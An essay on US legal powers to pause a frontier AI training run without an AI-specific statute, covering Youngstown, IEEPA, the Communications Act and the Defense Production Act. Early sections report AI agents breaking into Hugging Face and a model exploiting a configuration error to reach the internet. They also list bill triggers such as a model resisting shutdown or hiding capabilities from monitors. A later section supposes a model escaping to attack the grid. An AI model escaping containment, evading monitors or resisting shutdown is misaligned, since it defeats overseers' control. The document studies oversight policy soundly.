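# Legal authority to halt or pause frontier AI training without an AI-specific statute

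## What it means to stop a training run without an AI statute

A training run is the continuous computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces an artificial intelligence (AI) model from data. Companies pay for the largest runs themselves and carry them out in data centres on private land. No federal statute in the United States gives a public authority the power to stop one. Several bills on the subject were before Congress in 2026, but it had passed none by late November. This left AI companies under state laws and general-purpose statutes (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

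Governments hold many older powers over property, land use, trade, utilities, hazards and territory. They have used them to close gold mines in wartime, freeze construction around a mountain lake and ban laboratory experiments inside a city. Courts have hardly considered whether governments could use the same powers to halt or pause the training of a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as any other in existence).

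### What a run needs

A training run needs chips, a building to house and cool them, electricity, engineers, data and money. Meta published unusually full figures for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. It trained the model on up to 16,384 Nvidia processors and reported 30.84 million processor-hours, or about 78 days if all the processors ran throughout. During one 54-day period the run stopped 466 times, mostly because hardware failed. Each time it restarted from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model.

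A legal order can target any of these inputs. Export rules cover chips, and zoning and building permits cover the site. Utility regulators and air-quality agencies have some authority over electricity. Staff come under the "deemed export" rule, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Privacy, copyright and consumer law govern the data, and the federal review of foreign investment can block some of the capital. It is harder to order a company to stop a particular job on its own machines, because Congress wrote none of the general statutes in those terms. Officials who want that result usually have to act through one of the inputs.

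The choice of input matters because a power cut doesn't erase a checkpoint, the saved state of a training run. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion parameters takes up some tens of terabytes at most, so a company that loses one site can resume there later, or continue elsewhere if it has enough chips. Only an order that applies to the company, or to the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which together with its architecture make a working copy), still applies if the work moves.

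### A standard example

Suppose an American company plans a 100-day training run at a one-gigawatt site on private land in a US state. It uses only private funding, and some of its engineers are foreign nationals. The 100 days are a round figure because frontier companies rarely publish the length of their runs. Meta's 78-day run is among the better-documented cases. The industry has been building towards one-gigawatt sites. Meta announced a cluster of about that power in Ohio for 2026, and the developer Crusoe planned 1.2 gigawatts for the campus that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas.

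Drawing one gigawatt for 100 days uses 2.4 million megawatt-hours, about what 230,000 American homes use in a year. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion. If the owner writes off $50 billion over five years, each idle day costs about $27 million.

The law applies differently at two stages of this project. At stage A, the site is unfinished and the company still lacks its final permits. At stage B, the training run is on day 30.

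At stage A, an authority can often get its way by withholding something the company needs, which the company must then go to court to obtain. At stage B, somebody must issue an order against a working business. By then the company may hold a vested right, which is a landowner's protected claim to have a project judged under the rules that applied before they changed. It may also allege a regulatory taking, a restriction on property so severe that the Constitution requires compensation. Delay now favours the company, because only 70 days remain. A federal agency commonly needs a year or more to write a rule in the ordinary way, with a published draft and a public comment period, so the model would exist long before the rule did.

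### No law, general law, AI law

Public debate tends to conflate stops that rest on no law, stops under a general law, and stops under a statute written for AI.

The best-known pauses of 2026 belong to the first group. In July, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (the phase in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It did not restart its largest planned run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, until 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic also held back some of its riskier training for several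 weeks that summer.

The companies made these decisions themselves. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" that it would delay the model. A company can also reverse a voluntary commitment. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, but Axios noted that it rolled back that commitment in February 2026.

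Governments can also act without legal authority, by asking. On 26 June OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, explaining that the government had requested this. The administration had no licensing power to cite, since the executive order of 2 June provided for a voluntary framework, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). But two weeks before the GPT-5.6 release, the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. The Center for American Progress's advocacy article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) treats that step as an implicit threat to every other developer. The timing is consistent with this reading, though OpenAI spoke only of "ongoing engagement". Such a request also leaves a court with little to review, since the company has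 agreed to it.

When an official uses a general law to stop a training run, a judge can review the order. The judge decides whether a statute written for some other purpose covers what the official did, for reasons that the statute recognises. A county that refuses a data centre permit has to justify the refusal by noise, water or traffic, even if its residents fear the model. The Commerce Department has to justify its order by foreign access. Judges sometimes look behind the stated reason. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court sent back a decision on the census because the department's explanation was contrived.

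An AI-specific statute would remove that difficulty by naming the danger and the remedy. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced such a bill on 23 July 2026. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to cut off users' access to a model or shut the system down once the Secretary determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include a model interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, a model concealing its capabilities from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. A company that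 disobeyed would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

The bill would probably still not cover the standard example. It applies to companies that offer a system to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and a model on day 30 of its training has neither users nor revenue. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The department could widen the definitions by rule, but the maximum fine would still be less than the $27 million a day that an idle site costs in the example, so deterrence would have to come from the Attorney General's power to sue for further relief. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

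A rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, applies more directly to training. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). One of its two authors was reworking it in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). California, New York and Illinois have moved ahead of Congress and passed laws on AI oversight, transparency and accountability, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

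The European Union has had an AI-specific statute, the AI Act, since 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if the developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission, which can order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. However, the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so these remedies are aimed at distribution rather than at stopping training.

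### Whether the existing powers are enough

The broadest study of American federal powers is the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024). The Institute asked whether the government could, without new legislation, track and license AI hardware and the creation and spread of frontier models. Its short answer was "no", but it also ranked existing authorities by how useful they are likely to be.

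The Defense Production Act, the Korean War law on directing industry for national defence, comes first. In theory the President could use it to allocate chips only to companies that meet safety conditions, a use the Institute calls unprecedentedly aggressive. Export controls come second. The Institute expected new uses of them soon, and the 2026 order against Anthropic's models confirmed this. Conditions on federal contracts could also bind a developer, but not one that can do without federal money.

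One of the stranger powers is section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the President, in a proclaimed national emergency, close devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. Read loosely, that might include the computers in a data centre, but a judge would have to accept that a training cluster is suitable for navigation. No President had ever used the power. Copyright is stranger still, because private plaintiffs would bring the case. The Institute thought an injunction (a court order) against training on protected books could briefly halt large runs across the country, but it expected Congress to step in if that happened.

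Parts of the survey are out of date because it relies on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in 2025. Its "no" is also about a licensing regime, which would have to cover every developer for years. The standard example, a stop of some weeks at one site, requires much less statutory authority. The survey covers only federal law, so it omits county zoning boards, state utility commissions and local air-quality agencies, which may have the most direct power over the project at stage A.

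Other writers mostly agree with the Institute about the presidency. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) examines the Defense Production Act, the Communications Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which covers transactions with a foreign element, and concludes that none is a sound basis for compelling developers to submit models for vetting. *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?* (Rinehart, 2024) finds no clear provision for a pause in the Defense Production Act or the emergency statutes. It also raises a First Amendment objection, because federal appeals courts have treated source code as speech. That objection looks weaker than the statutory one. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein v. United States*, the case on which Rinehart mainly relies, when it agreed to rehear it. The other case, *Junger v. Daley*, still stands, but it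 concerned a professor who wanted to publish encryption programs, which is quite different from running a private computation.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, claims that the US government could already require companies to pace frontier development "today with essentially no further preparation". Its simplest proposal is to make companies spend all their computing power on serving outside customers, which leaves none for training. Milder versions would reserve 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, or would bar companies from using any model less than about nine months old to automate AI research. These are workable ideas about what to measure and who should check it, but the claim that the government already has the legal power to impose them is much weaker. The group names no statute that would give it that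 power, mentions the Defense Production Act only as a possible way to influence the supply of computing power, and concedes that some proposals may need Congress.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog replied that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, training runs or caps on capability. The commenter also cited *Learning Resources v. Trump*, in which the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, as a sign of how the justices view new uses of old emergency laws. A blog comment is not a legal authority, but the point about the statutes is sound. The proposals target the computation itself, where general law provides the least basis for intervention.

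### Where public authority comes from

A claim that the government could stop a training run needs to specify which government and under what power. States start with the broadest authority because their police power is a general power to protect health, safety and welfare, and a state legislature needs no grant from Congress to use it. Legislatures often delegate part of this power to counties and cities, which is why a city can impose a moratorium, a temporary official stop on an activity or on permits for it. A local body that exceeds its delegated power acts *ultra vires*, or outside its legal powers, and its decision is void.

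Federal law can also displace state and local rules, which is called pre-emption. The national AI framework of 2026 is a set of aims for legislation. MBHB's *Constitutional Collision* explains that the framework would give states less latitude over the development of AI than over its use, but would leave them police powers to enforce generally applicable laws. How far those powers would extend to data centre permits depends on the wording of any law Congress passes.

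Federal agencies have no such general power. The Commerce Department or the Environmental Protection Agency can do only what an act of Congress allows. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must show clear authorisation from Congress. An order against every frontier run in the country would almost certainly have that significance, but refusing one company a licence might not, which gives officials a reason to proceed case by case. Private parties can ask a judge to act where officials will not, but they need standing, which requires a concrete injury that the court can remedy.

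The President has powers delegated by Congress and a few that come directly from the Constitution, as commander-in-chief, in foreign affairs and in the duty to see that the laws are carried out. An executive order to a private company must rest on one of these two sources. If no statute fits the standard example at stage B, the President would have to argue that the Constitution alone gives the office authority to stop a private business in an emergency.

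## Presidential power and the 1952 steel seizure

In April 1952, President Harry Truman took over most of the American steel industry without relying on a statute, arguing that the Constitution gave him the power to do so. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). The decision is still the main authority on what a President may do to a private business without authorization from Congress.

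### The seizure

In late 1951 the steel companies and the United Steelworkers union could not agree on a new contract. The union gave notice of a strike for the end of December, then postponed it while the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body, looked for a settlement. The board proposed terms in March. The union accepted them, but the companies refused and wanted a price rise so large that President Truman thought it would wreck his controls on inflation. The union then called a national strike for 9 April.

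American troops were fighting in Korea at the time. A few hours before the strike was due, Truman told his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's mills so that production would continue. Sawyer told the company presidents to stay on as managers for the government. Truman reported to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later to say that it could reject the seizure, but Congress did not act.

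Truman had three statutes available and used none of them. The Selective Service Act of 1948 let the government seize a plant that failed to fill its compulsory orders. The Defense Production Act let the government condemn property, but the government's lawyers called that procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let a court delay a strike for up to 80 days, but Truman pointed out that the steelworkers had already worked for 100 days without a contract. Congress had considered and rejected letting the government seize plants in an emergency when it drafted Taft-Hartley.

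The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On 30 April a district judge ordered Sawyer to give up the mills, but an appeals court suspended the order the same day. The Supreme Court heard the case on 12 and 13 May and ruled for the companies on 2 June, by six votes to three.

### Justice Black's reasoning

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, held that Truman's order was valid only if a statute or the Constitution gave him the power to make it. The government did not claim that a statute authorised the seizure, so Black turned to the Constitution. The government's precedents on the commander-in-chief clause concerned officers in a theatre of war, and he declined to extend them to a labour dispute at home. He also held that the President's duty to see that the laws are carried out did not authorise the seizure, because that duty presupposes that somebody else has made the laws. Black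 observed that Truman's order, like a statute, gave reasons for a policy, announced the policy and authorised an official to issue further rules.

If a president ordered a halt to AI training without citing a statute, the order would be much like the 1952 steel seizure order. Under Justice Black's reasoning, it would be void no matter how real the danger was.

Of the justices in the majority, only Black and William O. Douglas insisted on specific authority in a statute or the Constitution, according to the encyclopedia article *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*. Justice Tom Clark, who agreed only with the result, thought that a President had extensive power in a grave emergency but had to follow any procedure Congress had laid down. Four of the nine justices, Clark and the three dissenters, therefore accepted some emergency power without a statute.

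Chief Justice Fred Vinson's dissent is the best source for a President who wants to act alone. He stressed that Congress had voted the money and troops for the war, that nobody had contradicted the Defense Secretary's sworn statement on ammunition, and that Truman had offered to abide by whatever Congress decided. But his argument depended on the scale of the threatened shutdown, which would have stopped all basic steel production in the country. He wrote that the case did not require anyone to consider the seizure of a farm, a corner grocery or "even a single industrial plant", and the standard example is a single industrial plant.

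### Jackson's three categories

Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence than on Black's opinion, which Jackson also joined. As President Roosevelt's attorney general, Jackson had defended the 1941 seizure of an aircraft factory, which the government now cited as a precedent. He replied that a judge could not treat an advocate's press statements as law, even when he had been the advocate.

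Jackson argued that a President's power rises and falls with the position of Congress, and he sorted the possibilities into three categories:

1. The President acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress. Power is then at its maximum, because it combines the President's own authority with everything that Congress can delegate.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. The President can rely only on independent constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on theory.
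3. The President acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Power is then at its "lowest ebb", and a court can uphold the act only if Congress has no say over the subject at all.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. The government had conceded that no statute authorised it, and Congress had already legislated for such a crisis by providing three other ways of dealing with it.

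Suppose a President orders the company in the standard example to stop on day 30 and cites only the Constitution. The order falls outside the first category because it claims no authorization from Congress. Government lawyers would argue that it belongs in the second, because no act of Congress permits or forbids a halt to training. They could add that Congress voted down the seizure power in 1947, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act are still pending. A judge can infer little about the will of Congress from a bill in committee.

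The company would argue that an order against a domestic training run falls into the third category, because the President would be using a power that Congress had removed. Congress has decided in some detail when a President may interfere with private industry in an emergency. In 1977 it passed IEEPA, the emergency law on foreign transactions, to replace an older wartime law in peacetime emergencies. It deliberately left out the older law's power over purely domestic transactions.

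For a wholly domestic run, the company probably has the stronger argument that the third category applies, although its case is weaker than the steel companies' was because Congress wrote none of these statutes with computation in mind. The choice of category may not matter much, because even in the second the President needs some independent power. Jackson read the commander-in-chief clause narrowly where a President uses it at home because of "a lawful economic struggle between industry and labor" rather than a rebellion. A President would therefore be in the strongest position if the run were itself the source of an attack, for instance if a partly trained model had broken out of the site and was damaging the electricity grid, and in a much weaker one if the only ground were a forecast that the finished model will be dangerous.

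### IEEPA and foreign interests

A President needs a statute to act within the first category. Center for American Progress' *The White House* lists IEEPA among the emergency powers that could be used on AI, while Ball and Frazier dismiss it in one sentence as a basis for vetting American developers. Whether IEEPA applies depends largely on who owns the property.

IEEPA imposes three main conditions. The President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must come wholly or in large part from outside the United States. The order must concern property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest".

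Declaring an emergency is the easy part, because the President can do it alone. Congress can end the emergency only by a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Dozens of emergencies are in force, the oldest declared in 1979 over the Iranian hostage crisis. Another, declared in April 2015, concerns malicious cyber activity directed from abroad. As the Institute for Law & AI explains, the Biden administration relied on it in January 2024 to propose that American cloud companies report foreign customers who might be training powerful models for cyber attacks.

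It is harder to show that the threat has a foreign source. If officials fear that an American company will lose control of its own model, the threat starts in the United States. They would have to describe it differently, for example as the danger that a foreign intelligence service will steal the weights. That danger is real, but it is a better reason to order tighter security than to stop the training run.

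Congress has also limited what the President can do under IEEPA. The Berman Amendment of 1988, widened in 1994, bars the President from using the act to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information and informational materials. Its examples include publications, films, photographs and compact discs. In 2020 two federal judges, in Washington and Philadelphia, relied on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

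The Institute for Law & AI considers it unsettled whether model weights count as informational materials. In discussing the First Amendment, it notes the argument that weights direct a computer but mean nothing to a human reader. That argument would also help the government here. A company could answer that a compact disc is equally unreadable without a machine, and that Congress wrote the exemption to apply regardless of format.

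Rinehart sees the amendment as a serious obstacle to shutting down computer programs and communication services. It is less of an obstacle to stopping a training run, because the exemption protects imports and exports, and a run on private land in one state involves neither. The company would have to argue that halting the run indirectly prohibits the export of a model that does not yet exist. The amendment would matter much more if the order prevented the company from releasing the weights abroad.

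### The 2026 tariff ruling

In 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on nearly every trading partner, and small businesses and twelve states sued. On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the statute does not authorise tariffs, with Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissenting. The main question was whether the President's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property included the power to impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax.

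Roberts also applied the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress, to the President. Earlier majorities had used it to reject claims of broad power based on vague wording. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" did not let the Environmental Protection Agency force a national move away from coal. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the power to "waive or modify" student loan rules did not let the Education Secretary cancel $430 billion of debt. The government argued in the tariff case that emergency statutes and foreign affairs should be exempt. Roberts rejected both exemptions and repeated Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers tend to kindle emergencies.

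Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justice Elena Kagan, with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary because the ordinary reading of the statute led to the same result. The dissenters would have exempted foreign affairs from the doctrine. So three justices voted to apply it to an emergency statute, and they disagreed about what it is. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that Congress must speak clearly before a President can claim an extraordinary power, while Barrett treats it as the ordinary reading of a statute in context, including the fact that the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress.

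The ruling limits IEEPA's use for AI less than its result suggests. Kagan pointed out that the statute combines nine verbs with eleven objects, making 99 possible actions, and that apart from the one in dispute, none of them raises revenue. The verbs include "prohibit" and the objects include the "use" of property, so a President who forbids the use of a foreign-owned computing cluster is much closer to the text than one who taxes imports. The majority opinion also describes blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as normal uses of the law.

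A broad order would bring the doctrine back into consideration. Stopping the standard run for its remaining 70 days would idle about $1.9 billion of equipment time, at the $27 million a day estimated earlier. Roberts noted that "billions of dollars in compliance costs" were at stake in *West Virginia*, so halting even one site comes near the range in which some justices start to ask for clear statutory language. An order covering every frontier developer would be well within that range. No President has used IEEPA to stop a domestic company's own computation, and Roberts counted a similar lack of precedent heavily against the tariffs.

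### Ownership, investors and customers

If Americans own the company, the site and the chips, there is almost no foreign property interest for IEEPA to reach. This is true even if the chips were made in Taiwan, because the manufacturer has no interest in them once the company has paid. Officials might point to foreign engineers' employment contracts and perhaps some shares. But that argument would give the President control of any business with a foreign employee, which would include most large companies in the country, and even Kagan's ordinary reading of the statute seems unlikely to allow that.

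Foreign investors, who are common in the industry, make the government's case easier to argue. Japan's SoftBank, for example, is among OpenAI's largest shareholders. The Treasury's sanctions rules define an interest in property as one "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect", which could include a minority stake. But under ordinary company law, shareholders own their shares, not the company's machines. The government would have a stronger argument if a foreign bank held a mortgage over the chips or if the landlord were foreign.

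The more natural order would freeze the investor's stake or forbid its next payment. At stage A, when the site is unfinished, this could delay the project until the company found other funding. By day 30, the company has spent most of the investor's money. The company could also remove the foreign interest by buying out the investor.

The President can regulate sales to foreign customers. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a President could require American developers to pass a safety evaluation before they sell AI subscriptions abroad. This might persuade a company to slow down, as an export licence might, but it would not oblige the company to stop training. If a foreign customer has rented part of the cluster, the President has a better claim to cancel the lease, but the company could then use those chips for its own training run.

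### Section 606(c) of the Communications Act

Section 606(c) has no foreign-interest requirement, so it would apply equally to an American-owned training run and to one with foreign investors or customers. Lawyers often cite it as section 706, its number in the Act since Congress renumbered it in 1984. In a proclaimed emergency, it permits the closure of any station for radio communication and of any device that can emit radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles.

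Congress added the second kind in 1951, when it feared that Soviet bombers would find American cities by following radio signals. A data centre meets half of the definition because its processors switch at one or two gigahertz and leak a little radiation at those frequencies. But the leakage is faint and the building blocks much of it, so a pilot five miles away could not steer by it.

The Institute for Law & AI considers a looser reading, under which the President could close computers running AI systems that can help someone navigate, such as a chatbot that gives directions. This reading treats the software as the navigational aid, but Congress was concerned with the signal. It would also let the President close every phone with a map on it. And a model still in training is not being used to give directions.

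Under the remaining power, over radio stations, the President could close a microwave link or a wireless network at the site, but a training cluster would keep running because it moves its data over cables. A neighbouring provision, section 606(d), covers wire communication but requires a war or a threat of war. Even then, cutting the site's outside lines would not in itself stop machines that already hold their training data.

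### Deference on national security

Government lawyers would reply that courts often defer to Presidents on national security, whatever the text seems to require, and they have some good precedents. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on travel from several countries and declined to look closely at the security reasons for it. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), it let President Reagan suspend American companies' claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed the hostages. The Court found that IEEPA did not authorise the suspension but upheld it, partly because Congress had long tolerated such settlements.

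The President had a broad immigration statute in the first of these cases and a diplomatic agreement with a foreign government in the second. A President ordering a domestic halt would have neither. The order might be closer to *Dames & Moore* if it carried out an agreement with China for both countries to pause training. Even then, the company could cite *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), in which the Court held that the President could not enforce a treaty obligation against a state without legislation from Congress.

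Judges also defer more readily on facts than on authority. The steel companies won even though they did not dispute that a strike would endanger the war effort. In the tariff case, the government argued that no court could review the declaration of an emergency, and the Supreme Court ruled against the government on the wording of the statute. A President can therefore expect courts to be sympathetic to a claim that a model is dangerous, but much less so to a claim that IEEPA or section 606(c) covers it.

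Deference may help the government most while the case is pending. An appeals court worried about national security can leave a doubtful order in force until it has heard full argument. Truman kept the steel mills for 55 days, including 33 after the district judge ruled against him. A halt of the same length, starting on day 30, would cost the company in the standard example about $1.5 billion in idle equipment. The company might not recover that money, since Black noted that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could be compensated for an unlawful seizure. It would still have its checkpoint and could resume training the day it won.

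## The wartime closure of gold mines and the Defense Production Act

On 8 October 1942 the War Production Board, the agency that directed the American wartime economy, issued Order L-208, which required most of the country's gold mines to close. The mines were private and lawful, and the board acted under a general power to allocate scarce resources. The order is probably the closest American precedent for an industry-wide halt to AI training.

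The War Production Board closed gold mines because it wanted their machinery, spare parts and skilled workers for copper and other metals with military uses, not because anyone claimed that gold mining was dangerous. Earlier in 1942, it had cut the mines' priority for new equipment. Order L-208 then gave owners seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to stop everything except repairing machines and keeping shafts safe. The order exempted the smallest mines, and the board revoked it in June 1945, after almost 33 months.

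The same timetable would work for the standard example. If officials issued such an order on day 30, the company would have to stop new computation by day 37, but it could still maintain its machines and preserve its checkpoint.

The War Production Board's authority came from the Second War Powers Act of 1942, which let the President allocate materials and facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions and to such extent" as he thought necessary when defence needs caused a shortage. This wording did not mention gold mines or closures. L-208 still rested on a statute, unlike the steel seizure ten years later, for which President Truman claimed no statutory authority. That would put L-208 in the first of Justice Jackson's categories, where presidential power is greatest.

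### The mine owners' claim

In 1952 Congress allowed the owners to sue for compensation, and the Court of Claims found for several of them. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). Justice Harold Burton reasoned that the government had never occupied or used the mines and had only stopped the owners from consuming scarce equipment and labour. In 1951 the Court had made the government pay for losses at a coal mine, but in that case officials had taken possession of the mine to avert a strike.

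Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. He thought L-208 had deprived the owners of their mines as completely as a seizure would have, and that compensation should not depend on whether officials formally took possession.

Under Burton's reasoning, a government that orders a computing cluster to sit idle but leaves it with its owner is less likely to have to pay compensation than one that seizes it, even if the owner loses the same amount. Courts have since developed other tests for a regulatory taking, so the 1958 decision wouldn't settle the question by itself.

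The decision also relied heavily on the war. Burton wrote that the demands of war would otherwise be "insufferable", and that temporary economic restrictions are insignificant beside the loss of life. A court could deny compensation in peacetime, but it would need a different reason. The owners were suing for money 13 years after the order had ended, so the justices did not have to decide whether to reopen a mine. A company stopped on day 30 of a training run would be asking a judge to let it resume.

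### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. The Act repeated the 1942 allocation wording almost exactly, covering materials and facilities, and Congress later added services. It allowed the President to use the power in peacetime. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the President can use Title I, which covers priorities and allocations, whenever he "deems" it necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence.

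Title II of the original Act let the government requisition equipment and materials, but Congress allowed it to lapse in 1953. Officials can therefore no longer use the Act to take a developer's chips. They would have to leave the chips with the company and control how it uses them, as the War Production Board did with mining machinery.

Title I contains two main powers, which Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. The priorities power lets the government move its order to the front of a company's queue, and the government uses it regularly, including for software. The allocation power lets the government control who may have materials, services and facilities, and on what conditions. The government used it to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and to keep medical supplies in the country during the COVID-19 pandemic.

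Otherwise, presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the 1950s, so courts have had few chances to set its limits. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who described the power's wording as the kind that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

The Act's definition of facilities includes almost every kind of building, so it covers data centres. The Commerce Department's regulations are even more helpful to the government because they provide for a "directive", a type of allocation order that can require a company to stop or reduce production, or forbid it to use a facility for a particular purpose. The Act also exempts its regulations from the ordinary rulemaking procedure. The Act normally requires 30 days for public comment, but officials can waive this in an emergency. This removes much of the delay that would otherwise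 let a 100-day training run finish before the government could act.

Wilful disobedience is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison or a fine of up to $10,000. The fine is trivial for a company with a $50 billion site, but its executives would probably take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court for an injunction.

### Information and voluntary agreements

Section 705 lets the government demand reports and inspect records. President Biden used it for AI in an October 2023 executive order, which required companies to report on the training of any model that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, ten times the European Union's threshold. They also had to report how they protected the weights and what they found when they tested the model for dangerous behaviour. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required quarterly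 reports, but President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

The training run in the standard example would easily exceed Biden's reporting threshold. Under a similar order, officials could therefore learn that the run was under way and what the company had found so far, but the order would not let them stop it. Republicans called even the reporting requirement "overreach", according to Rozenshtein.

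Section 708 concerns voluntary agreements between companies. Competing developers that agree among themselves to stop training risk an antitrust lawsuit, because they are jointly restricting output. Section 708 would give them a defence if the government sponsored the agreement and the Attorney General found that nothing less harmful to competition would serve the purpose.

The Trump administration used this section for munitions in June 2026. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported that a presidential memo let the Pentagon bring arms manufacturers together to deal with bottlenecks. The arrangement allows cooperation that might otherwise count as anti-competitive, but it took nine months to prepare, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. An agreement among AI developers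 could be faster because there are fewer of them, but it would not bind a company that refused to sign.

### Withholding chips

In its survey, the Institute for Law & AI considered a proposal to use Title I to allocate advanced chips only to developers that hold a government licence. The order would go to the chip manufacturer.

Section 101(b) of the Act is the main obstacle. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and that defence needs cannot be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The text ties these findings to civilian distribution, although the Congressional Research Service describes them as a condition on Title I in general.

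A President could probably make the first finding for AI chips, but the second is much harder. The Pentagon needs far fewer chips than the large AI companies do, and if it lacks them, it can use its priorities power to buy them ahead of everyone else. The government would have to explain why it must also control every other buyer. A licensing scheme for the whole industry would also invite a challenge under the major questions doctrine.

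This approach works best at stage A, before the chips arrive. At stage B the company already has them, so the government would need a directive about their use. L-208 is a helpful precedent for such a directive because it restricted equipment that mine owners already possessed.

### Putting other work first

The second proposal is to fill the developer's machines with other work. The government would place a "rated order", which the company must fulfil before its ordinary business. If the order were large enough, the company would have no computing power left for training. AI Futures Project's plan to reserve all of a company's computing power for customers could, in principle, work this way.

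Rozenshtein notes that a company may normally reject a rated order for a service it does not provide, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A developer that does not rent out raw computing power could reject an order for it on that ground, but would find it harder to refuse an order for access to a model it already sells.

A greater problem is the size of the order, because occupying a gigawatt of computing takes an enormous number of requests and each contract has to promote the national defence. Ordinary chatbot subscriptions do not obviously qualify. The government could give priority to electricity companies or hospitals that use AI to find weaknesses in their software, because the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. But if the developer had spare capacity at another site, it could serve them from there and continue training at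 the first.

The government, or whichever customer held the rated contract, would also have to pay. Equipment alone would cost about $1.9 billion for 70 days. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, would cover about a week of that.

### An act to promote production

The usual objection to both proposals is that Congress wrote the Act to increase production. Its name suggests this, and Title III offers loans and purchases to companies that expand their capacity. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have used the Act to subsidise favoured industries under an ever wider definition of national defence. The recent uses that Grabow criticises were also aimed at increasing production.

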